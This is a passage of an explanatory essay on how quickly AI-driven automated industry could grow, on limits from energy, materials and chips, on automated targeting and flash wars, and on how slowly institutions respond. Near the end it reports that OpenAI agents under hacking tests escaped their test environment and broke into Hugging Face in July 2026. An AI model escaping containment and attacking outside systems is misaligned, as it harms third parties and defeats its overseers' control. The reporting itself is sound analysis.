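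Better sensors might also answer part of Brooks's objection. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee for their debate, mentions the argument that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lidar alongside cameras. City News Service reports that AgiLink, an offshoot of AgiBot, is selling a hand that the company claims is the first with touch sensors over its whole surface. Such a hand could supply the missing data, but a robot would still have to learn how to use it.

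### The work that would be left

Binder guesses that if people tried to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of the tasks. One is routing cables. Machines can cut, strip and join wires, but none can lay out a complete bundle. Another is work that a person does by feel, such as reaching behind a flange to plug in a connector. Repair is also hard because breakdowns differ and often happen in cramped places.

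New plants could avoid some of this work. Builders could leave room for robots to reach every cable, and robots could replace a whole faulty module and send it to a workshop for repair. Old plants would be harder to change, so owners would have to scrap some equipment early or keep paying people to look after it.

Binder thinks the remaining human work would do little to slow the build-up. If automation cut the labour needed for each building to a tenth of today's, the existing construction workforce could put up ten times as many buildings. People from other occupations could also help by following an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that such an arrangement might be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thinks it would need at least millions of people, because the remaining tasks are spread across the world. For example, if machines did 99 percent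 of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there to do the rest.

How long the change takes also depends on when AGI arrives, because manufacturers are already building and improving robots. Binder thinks that if AGI arrives in 2036, millions of robots could already be at work and the industry making them could be much larger, so the change would take less time than if it started today.

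## Limits from construction time, energy and materials

Even with all the robots it could use, an automated industry would need time, energy and materials to build new plants.

### How construction lag slows growth

Suppose a stock of capital *K* makes new capital at a rate *a*, so that *a* = 1 means it makes its own value in a year. If new capital takes a time *L* to install, the capital that comes into use today is what a smaller stock made *L* years ago:

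d*K*/d*t* = *aK*(*t* − *L*).

If the stock grows steadily at a rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of e<sup>−*gL*</sup> at that earlier time. The growth rate therefore satisfies

*g* = *a*e<sup>−*gL*</sup>.

Because *g* appears on both sides, the equation needs a numerical solution. The table gives the resulting doubling times for ordinary capital, which produces output equal to its own value in a year, and for two kinds that do so faster.

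| Construction lag | Capital makes its own value in a year | In three months | In a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 years | 2.1 months | 5 days |
| 3 months | 0.85 years | 3.7 months | 33 days |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 6.9 months | 2.9 months |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 10 months | 4.9 months |

A two-year lag makes ordinary capital take a little over twice as long to double, but it makes the fastest kind take 30 times as long. Steel in an unfinished factory could have gone into a machine that was already making more machines, and the loss is greater when everything else is growing faster. Over two years, industry that doubles every year grows fourfold, while industry that doubles every month grows about 17-million-fold. With a two-year lag, capital that is 52 times as productive doubles only four times as fast.

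The lag is usually shorter than the construction time, because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the average item in a six-month project is used about three months before completion. With no lag, Binder's model economy doubles in about 10.5 months. A half-year lag for both buildings and equipment raises that to 14 months, and a two-year lag for buildings raises it to 18. Ordinary delays therefore allow doubling every year or two.

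Construction delays are a much bigger problem for doubling in weeks. The fastest large factories have taken about eight months to build, which means an average lag of about four months between investment and production. With that lag, even machines that produced their own value every week would need about 40 days to double.

### Energy payback time

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If all the energy from such panels went into making more of them, their number would grow by a tenth each day and double in about a week. Because every factory uses energy, an economy that ran on these panels could grow faster than that only while its factories kept finding ways to use less energy per unit of output.

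In the fourth part of his series, Binder puts the energy payback time of present-day energy sources at around a year. The shortest possible doubling time would then be about eight months, even if energy were the only constraint. If half the energy went to other uses, the minimum would be about 17 months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also estimates how fast the whole economy could grow on different energy sources. In each electric case, one source supplies all the power, and electricity replaces oil, gas and coal throughout industry. The figures below are doubling times in years if plants run around the clock.

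| Energy supply | At 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.9 | |
| The same, with oil and gas needing five times as much equipment | 1.2 | |
| Solar without storage | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Wind | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Binder concludes that, at today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. That estimate fits solar power with batteries. Nuclear power looks faster in the table, but the figures leave out construction time, and a typical French reactor took about six years to build even when France was building dozens.

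A reader of Binder's first post objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little for a reliable supply from solar panels, and Binder agreed. If another four hours slowed growth as much as the first four, the doubling time at 2023 costs would be roughly two and a half years. Factories could instead run mostly by day, but their machinery would then stand idle at night.

### A solar grid designed to multiply

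Binder's fourth part examines how much engineers could shorten the payback time by designing a power system for fast growth. An ordinary solar panel has to survive outdoors for about 25 years, and most of its weight is there to make it last that long. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year would be good enough.

His panel is a thin plastic film that a machine unrolls on the ground and fastens with steel staples. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it would deliver 40 watts on average, or about 3.5 megajoules a day, so it would generate the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. With cables, converters, a 1,000-kilometre power line and batteries made mainly from iron ore, the whole system would take 10.4 days to do the same.

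| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the system | 7 days |
| Also the energy to build the factories that make it | 13 days |
| Also the time to process materials and build those factories | 16 days |

The 16-day doubling time depends on very fast construction. Binder had Claude estimate how long robots would need to build each kind of plant. The estimates were mostly two to three weeks, but up to five for the hottest plants, because a furnace lining can crack if it heats up too quickly. Nobody has built a large factory nearly that fast. If every plant took eight months, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did, Binder's equation would give a doubling time of about 39 days. He gets a similar figure, 32 days, with no lags if factories need as much equipment and as many buildings as they do today.

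Some of the technology is also unproven. The panels use two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that moisture can damage, and nobody yet makes such panels on a large scale. The batteries need a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Still, even if the system took three times as much energy to make as Binder estimates, it would generate that much energy in about a month. Today's solar farms take far longer to generate the energy used to make them.

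Binder also had to design around slow processes. The best switches for power converters use silicon carbide, but its crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks. He uses ordinary silicon instead. This makes the converter's iron core about 2.7 times heavier, but the extra metal is a fairly small drawback in this case.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every material in the system reached its minimum, the time the system takes to generate the energy used to build it would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. Binder thinks nuclear and fossil fuel plants could in principle do this in days or weeks too. He chose solar because reactors are large and slow to build, while fossil fuels run out and warm the climate.

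A fast-growing energy supply would not make the rest of industry grow as quickly. One version of Binder's model uses today's methods without the parts that serve only people. Making energy free in that version cuts the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half, and machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with the new power system, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

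### Metals and oil

Miners generally start with the best ore, so metals take more work to extract as production grows. Copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Halving the metal content doubles the amount of rock a mine must dig and crush for each ton of metal.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much equipment each ton of material would need if the economy grew with today's technology. A value of 2 means twice as much as now.

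| Material | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, for strong magnets | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Oil | 2 | Not enough oil | Not enough oil |

These increases hardly affect the growth rate, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.78 a year. Binder estimates a reduction of about 0.02 for all the metals together.

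Copper could become a harder limit after three or four doublings. At ten times today's output, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 percent copper. Below about 0.1 percent, ore usually has no separate copper minerals. The copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current but weighs about half as much, and the Earth's crust contains far more aluminium than industry could use.

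Oil would run short much sooner. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. By Binder's estimate, about 500 billion barrels went into making today's buildings and equipment. Building as much again while keeping everything running would take 700 to 1,000 billion. An economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and one five times as large would need more than there is.

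A reader replied that firms already make oil from coal and natural gas commercially, though on a small scale. Binder answered that his limit applies only to today's production methods, and that there are plenty of substitutes. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly claims that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's GDP. Both claims are about current industry, so they show that a much larger economy would have to change its materials and energy sources, which would take time and investment, but they don't set a maximum size for the economy.

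The same reader worried about gold and silver, calculating that extracting today's quantities from common rock would cost more than the output of the whole economy. That overstates the problem for gold, because electronics makers use only a few hundred tonnes a year and people hold more than 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bullion. Silver is a greater concern because industry uses much more of it, including in ordinary solar panels. Binder's film panel contains neither metal but needs caesium and iodine. Known reserves of both would run out before the panels could supply 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present energy use. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and redesigning the panel to avoid caesium.

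Dysprosium may matter more for robots, because it lets the magnets in compact motors keep working at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium they wanted. Motors can use cheaper magnets, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so a robot's joints would be heavier or weaker.

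### Advanced chips

The difficulty of expanding chip production is the strongest current objection to yearly doubling. Every automated worker needs computing power, and a modern chip factory takes years to build and bring up to full production. Printing the finest circuits also requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it ships a few dozen a year.

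A reader of Binder's first post suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year with current technology. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital in his model, even if they cost much more than he assumes, and that planners can make up for long lead times by building more factories. The reader doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly. He thought chips might become the bottleneck after a few doublings, if not at the first, but he still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that his data might hide the problem by grouping them into a broader category.

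Binder's answer works better for an economy that is already growing steadily. If industry doubles every year and a chip factory takes three years to open, builders must always be working on enough factories for an economy eight times as large. Data centres are only about half a percent of output in his fastest-growing economy, so even eight times as much spending on them would be affordable. But when this growth begins, nobody will have started those extra factories three years earlier. ASML's suppliers would also have to expand before ASML could, and each has its own lead time. The reader's objection is therefore most convincing for the first several years.

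The severity of the shortage would depend on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers, so 10 million chips could do the work of 160 million people, roughly the number employed in the United States. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing, the same work would take a billion chips. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase in the computing needed could slow growth a lot, but expects AI to become more efficient before long. According to another reply in the discussion, older kinds of chips are much easier to make in large numbers than the most advanced ones. Older chips could run a robot's motors and sensors, but data centres would need many more of them, and more electricity, to do the same AI work.

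Demand can grow faster than an industry can expand. In 2026, for example, computer memory makers have been unable to meet demand from AI data centres, and some forecasters expect the shortage to last through 2030. If those forecasts are right, an industry with eager customers and plenty of money will need at least four years to catch up. Caution may explain part of the delay, since memory makers lost a lot of money when earlier booms ended. A government could remove that risk by guaranteeing to buy the chips, but it would still have to wait for new factories to be built.

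Data centres have also run short of electricity, but their owners have found a quicker solution by generating power on site. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI chips and data centres, describes how xAI built a gigawatt-scale power plant in Mississippi when neighbouring Tennessee couldn't deliver power on time. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published in the firm's newsletter, reports 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site generation, about as much capacity as 75 large nuclear reactors. These orders suggest that a slow grid needn't stop a rich buyer, though the generators still have to be delivered and put into operation. A shortage of advanced chips is harder to get around, because no other industry makes a close substitute.

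### How large industry could grow on Earth

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. At today's 18 terawatts, this direct heating is tiny compared with the warming from carbon dioxide. After several doublings of energy use, it would become significant, and solar panels would need a great deal of land.

The table assumes 40 watts per square metre of land, as in Binder's design. The last column assumes that all the energy adds new heat and that each extra watt per square metre of the Earth's surface eventually warms it by about 0.8°C, a mid-range estimate.

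| World energy use | Doublings from today | Share of all land, if solar | Eventual warming, if all of it is new heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatts | 2.5 | 2 percent | 0.2°C |
| 300 terawatts | 4 | 5 percent | 0.5°C |
| 1,000 terawatts | 6 | 17 percent | 1.5°C |
| 6,000 terawatts | 8 | All of it | 9°C |

All the energy released by nuclear and fossil fuels ends up as added heat. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would otherwise have reflected. This is a small amount on dark soil but can be large in a desert, where pale sand reflects roughly a third of the light. Dark panels there could absorb an extra 50 watts per square metre, slightly more than the electricity they would produce.

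Energy use could probably double four to six times before land or heat became a serious constraint, and about eight times before solar panels covered every continent. Davidson and Hadshar's range of ten to thirteen doublings looks too high for the Earth's surface. A 1,000-fold increase would need three times the Earth's land area, and a 10,000-fold increase would use slightly more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Industry could grow further by building at sea or in space, or by producing more with each unit of energy.

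These limits would not prevent a very large expansion. Four to six doublings of industry would multiply energy use 16 to 64 times. At one doubling a year, that would take four to six years.

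## How fast automated military action could go

Automated factories could produce weapons as well as more factories. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think the country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage if industry grows fast. How quickly depends on three kinds of military activity, which automation would speed up by very different amounts.

| Activity | Usual time | What automation could speed up | What would still take time |
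|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding and striking | Seconds to days | Finding targets, comparing options, giving orders | Checking targets, flight times |
| Moving and supplying forces | Days to months | Planning, driving, loading | Distance, fuel, damaged roads and ports |
| Producing weapons | Months to years | Factory work, design, management | Building plants, scarce parts, testing |

### Choosing targets

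Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically once a person switches them on. The crew would have too little time to approve each shot. Choosing what to attack used to take far longer and occupy many more people.

The American military now does much of this work with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. AI models mark possible targets. A user can then check a target, compare the weapons that could reach it and order a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the retired colonel who first ran the project as saying that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. By the bottleneck formula, making the gathering instant would make the whole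 job about 33 times as fast.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an American army corps used the Maven software system to match the performance of the more than 2,000 people who did targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official claims that language models make targeting a further five times faster.

In the war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within about a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

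CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But the American commander called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, when Maven didn't exist. The tenfold figure may describe how fast staff can process targets, which is only one limit on how many a military can hit. The later drop in pace also suggests that other limits matter. Planners can prepare an opening attack for months, but afterwards aircraft need repairs, stocks of weapons shrink and the easiest targets are gone. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pace was due to AI.

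A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people split the checking and worked all 24 hours, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time. On the first day of the war on Iran, American forces hit a school in a former military complex. Critics blame such errors on overreliance on AI, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, while the White House claims that every target was a legitimate military target. The public evidence doesn't show whether the software, old records or a hurried person caused the mistake. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that experts worry human approval is becoming a formality. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that militaries may give up human consideration to move faster as these tools become routine.

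### Drones and slow adoption

Drones still depend heavily on people. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said that Ukraine's front lines had tens of thousands of drones, most of them remotely controlled and hardly any working together. With one pilot per drone, flying 10,000 drones at once takes 10,000 pilots. If the drones could fly and coordinate themselves, one person could launch a hundred, and the number in use would depend on how many could be built and transported rather than how many pilots could be trained.

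Scharre expects small swarms in 15 to 20 years, and fighting too fast for people to manage in perhaps 30 or 40. He attributes most of the delay to procurement rules, military habits and the time needed to learn how to use a new weapon. He estimates that the American military is five to ten years behind the best AI, so a lead of six to twelve months over China in AI models would matter very little.

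The war with Iran suggests that software can spread faster than that. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and within a year and a half the military was reportedly using Claude through Maven in the war. A drone swarm would take longer to adopt because it requires building the drones and training units to fight alongside them.

### Flash wars

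Scharre's main worry about fast decisions is a "flash war", which he compares to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales within fractions of a second, and American share prices fell steeply, then mostly recovered, all in little more than half an hour. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the losses at about $1 trillion.

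A flash war might start when two rivals' automated ships and aircraft are operating close together. One craft does something unexpected, perhaps because of a fault, and the other side's system treats it as an attack and fires. The first side's system responds, and many exchanges could follow before a commander understood the first one. Testing might not reveal the danger, because neither side can test its software against the other's.

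During the 2010 stock market crash, an automatic five-second pause in an important futures market helped to stop the fall, and regulators later added more of these "circuit breakers". Scharre argued in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that battlefields have nothing similar. An exchange can halt all trading and cancel the worst trades, but no authority can stop both armies or undo a missile strike.

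Each side can still build delays into its own forces. Defense One (2015) argues that a person who must approve an action works as a "human circuit breaker". Its example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in 1983. He doubted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

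The harm a delay does depends on the decision. A ship that waits a minute before firing at an incoming missile may sink, but its government can take a day to decide whether to bomb the base that launched the missile. Commanders could therefore automate the defence and require human approval for anything that would widen the fight. Requiring approval would be harder where waiting might mean losing the weapons needed to respond, such as missiles in silos whose locations the enemy knows. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if competitors' machines made bad decisions faster.

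Human approval also doesn't guarantee that a crisis won't escalate quickly. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war between the United States and China in which neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons and leaders on both sides authorised the nuclear strikes. People can make a terrible decision quickly if machines give them bad information and little time. Still, Scharre knows of no war that started by accident, and he doubts that a collision between drones would start a full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse.

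### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks involve the fewest physical delays, so Scharre expects people to hand over control of them much sooner. He says Russian cyberattacks have taken down some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. Preparing an attack takes much longer, but AI is starting to shorten the preparation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has built a simulated attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker could run many attempts at once, and at that success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real network failed attempts might alert them.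 OpenAI's agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

The same abilities help defenders, who can search their own software for weaknesses and fix them before attackers find them. Scharre thinks attackers may still benefit more, because they can accept an unpredictable AI that breaks things, while defenders have to keep their own networks running. Fixes help only if people install them, and they often don't.

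### Moving and supplying forces

Faster decisions can make an army move faster, as Germany's defeat of France in 1940 showed. Germany attacked on 10 May. Its tanks crossed the river Meuse three days later and reached the Channel on 20 May, which cut off the strongest Allied armies. France signed an armistice on 22 June, about six weeks after the attack began. The Allies had more tanks, but German commanders had good radios and could act on their own. French orders could take a day or more to reach the front.

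Even this campaign kept stopping for supplies and reinforcements. Most German infantry walked, with horses pulling their wagons, and senior commanders halted the tanks more than once so the infantry could catch up. After reaching the coast, the army needed about two weeks to finish fighting in the north and regroup before it attacked southwards. The tanks had only a few hundred kilometres to cover, mostly on good roads. In 1941 the same army had to cover about 1,000 kilometres to reach Moscow, but it ran short of fuel, transport and winter equipment and never took the city. In both campaigns, Germany began with weapons it had spent years building.

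Robot trucks could drive day and night, and robot soldiers wouldn't need food, but they would still need fuel or charged batteries, ammunition and spare parts. Even if decisions were instant, a cargo ship travelling at 20 knots would take about 11 days to cover 10,000 kilometres. Scharre estimates that two countries could finish a large missile exchange within about ten hours, but that even a very fast ground invasion would take days or a couple of weeks.

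Automation can also slow an advance. In Ukraine, drones watch the front so closely that neither side can easily gather troops for an attack unnoticed, and the lines have hardly moved.

### What a head start in production is worth

Binder argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon without needing workers. A country with few people could then field more firepower than a much larger one. He adds that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival.

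If two countries start with equal industry and follow the same growth path, the leader's advantage is

2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>,

where *L* is the length of the lead and *T* is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a 6-month lead | Advantage from a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.09 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 16 times |
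| 1 month | 64 times | about 17 million times |

The last figure is far beyond what the Earth could support, so the leader would reach physical limits before its rival had begun. At the slower rates, the starting size of each economy matters as much as the lead. If the leader begins with half its rival's industry, a fourfold gain makes it only twice its rival's size.

The advantage would also take time to appear, because electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time in Binder's build-up. If a rival follows the same path two years later, the leader will have about 1.4 times as much electricity as its rival after four years and twice as much after six. Weapons output could grow much faster than electricity generation, as it did in the Second World War, but a frightened rival could also switch its existing factories to weapons.

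### Whether the lead would be decisive

Four times the production would be a large advantage in a long conventional war, but it might not overcome nuclear deterrence. Suppose a rival has 500 nuclear missiles and the leader can destroy each one, on the ground or in flight, with 99 percent probability. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 500 is less than 1 percent. At 99.9 percent per missile, it is about 61 percent. Scharre considers a successful disarming strike "super unlikely", because the attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment.

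A much larger lead might change this. If a country could afford four layers of defence, and each layer independently stopped 90 percent of missiles, only one missile in 10,000 would get through. But a weakness in the radar could affect all four layers at once. The rival would also see the defences being built, and could respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch at the first warning. Scharre thinks fear of American technology is already part of the reason for China's nuclear build-up. Even a leading country that couldn't disarm its rival could therefore make nuclear war more likely by appearing to try.

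Cheap weapons may help the weaker side in conventional defence too. Scharre says Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. He adds that, on paper, Russia should have won the war in 30 days. Morale and leadership explain much of why it didn't, but they might matter less if machines did the fighting.

A rival could also try to slow the leader's growth. Factories and power stations are large and can't move, and the White House's count of targets in Iran includes 1,450 connected with industry. Openly bombing a nuclear-armed country's factories would be extremely dangerous, so covert sabotage is more likely. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, and an automated factory would have even more software to attack. If industry doubled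 every year, delaying a leader with a two-year lead by one year would leave its industry twice the size of the rival's instead of four times.

Such an attack would work best early. Six months into a race with yearly doubling, the leader is only 1.4 times as large as a rival that hasn't started, but after three years it is eight times as large. A rival that expected to fall that far behind would have a reason to act before it was sure it needed to. If doubling took four years, the rival would have much longer to catch up, copy the technology or negotiate.

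### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they are a poor way to stop another country from building factories at home. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether economic growth alone could give a leading country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world completely.

If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change, so the argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and 6 percent annual growth, another starts with 40 percent and 4 percent, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The first is 1.5 times as large as the second at the start, 6 times after 15 years and about 50 times after 16 and a half, shortly before the equation must break down.

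Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a leader would need more than half of world output. It thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI, and notes that America and its allies already have more than half.

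No country makes everything it needs, either. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, but argues that a fast-growing country would soon recover. The speed of recovery depends on how quickly output doubles. Returning to the original level would take 11 days if output doubled every week, about 19 months if it doubled every year, and more than six years if it doubled every four years.

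Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by helping, say, German factories build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and stop others from copying the technology by spying, hacking or taking robots apart. Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance against authoritarian countries or by a small group that had seized power.

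A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects far fewer secrets to leak once AIs do all the sensitive work, because spies would have no people to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Those are large conditions, and Forethought's analysis deliberately excludes military intervention.

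A country that outproduces its rival might also gain a larger lead in the number of its weapons than in their quality. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with twice its rival's output could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken roughly 30 years to double their output, and they did so largely by inventing better technology. An economy that doubles by copying its existing factories, as in Binder's basic model, gets twice as many weapons of the same kind.

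A lead could disappear when growth stops. Once the leader reached the Earth's limits on land and heat, a rival two years behind could roughly catch up two years later, provided the leader had left it enough room. Forethought therefore emphasizes space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could make its lead permanent. Other countries would have good reason to stop it, and Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources.

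## Whether people and institutions could respond in time

Military systems may leave people only seconds to react, but factories take months to build, so governments might have longer to deal with automated industry. To respond, someone has to notice what is happening, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision. Suppose all of this takes two years. In that time, output that doubles every 15 years would grow by about 10 percent, and output that doubles every year would quadruple. If output doubles every week, industry will reach the Earth's physical limits long before the response is complete.

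### How much time a small start leaves

Suppose automated industry produces 1 percent of an economy's output and the rest of the economy doesn't grow. The automated sector has to grow 99-fold to equal the rest, which takes about 6.6 doublings. That is about 6.6 years if it doubles every year, or under seven weeks if it doubles every week. Halfway through that time, it still produces only about 9 percent of output.

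The later people notice the growth, the less time they have left:

| Automated share of output when people notice | Doublings left | Time left at yearly doubling | At monthly doubling | At weekly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months | 46 days |
| 5 percent | 4.2 | 4.2 years | 4.2 months | 30 days |
| 10 percent | 3.2 | 3.2 years | 3.2 months | 22 days |
| 20 percent | 2 | 2 years | 2 months | 14 days |

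Ordinary economic statistics would give a late warning. With yearly doubling, total output in this example grows by 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the second and about 4 percent in the third, which could look like a normal boom. Growth reaches 7.5 percent in the fourth year, and by the end of that year only 2.6 years are left. More detailed statistics arrive even later. The input-output tables that Binder uses depend on a survey the US Census Bureau runs every five years, and they take so long to compile that the latest full set covers 2017.

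Other signs could appear sooner. Binder expects investors in automated factories to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Officials could also count robots, orders for machine tools and requests for grid connections, which would show a change while the automated sector was still a tiny part of total output.

People could lose the ability to stop the automated sector well before it grew as large as the rest of the economy, if it no longer needed anything from them, or keep that ability long afterwards if they still controlled it. Still, the example shows why a response that is fast enough at one doubling time can be far too slow at another.

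### How long past responses took

The table converts some real response times into doublings. Most of the rows cover only one or two of the three steps.

| Response | Time taken | Doublings at one a year | At one a month | At one a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents (July 2026) | 1 week | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The Australian government hears of an AI agent's access to a Medicare portal (June to September 2026) | 12 weeks | 0.2 | 2.7 | 12 |
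| COVID-19, from published genome to first authorised vaccine (2020) | 11 months | 0.9 | 11 | 47 |
| Illinois's AI law, from signature to first audits (July 2026 to 2028) | About 1.5 years | 1.5 | 17 | About 75 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers (April 2021 to August 2026) | 5.3 years | 5.3 | 63 | 275 |

If automated industry doubled every year, even a process as slow as the European one would finish before automated industry produced half of all output, provided the process began when that share was 1 percent. If the process began at 10 percent, it would finish about two years too late. If automated industry doubled every week, only the first response in the table would be in time.

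Covid-19 vaccines were developed quickly, and most of the time went into testing. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March. Britain authorised a different vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, after a trial with tens of thousands of people. Russia had approved one in August without waiting for a large trial. Faster thinking could have saved only a few days of design work, though it might have helped in planning the trials and the factories.

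The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce those rules for another two years. The delay gave companies and regulators time to prepare, and Illinois legislators allowed a similar delay before audits. These timetables suit a technology that changes over decades. Legislators can move faster in an emergency, but only once they agree that there is one.

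The time each step takes also adds up. If people need three months to notice a problem, a year to decide on a response and a year to carry it out, they finish after two years and three months. An automated sector that doubled every year and started at 1 percent of output would still be below 5 percent by then. If it started at 20 percent, it would have matched the output of the rest of the economy three months before they finished.

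### Two AI incidents in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long it can take the right people to learn that something has happened. In one of them, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the main dates. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

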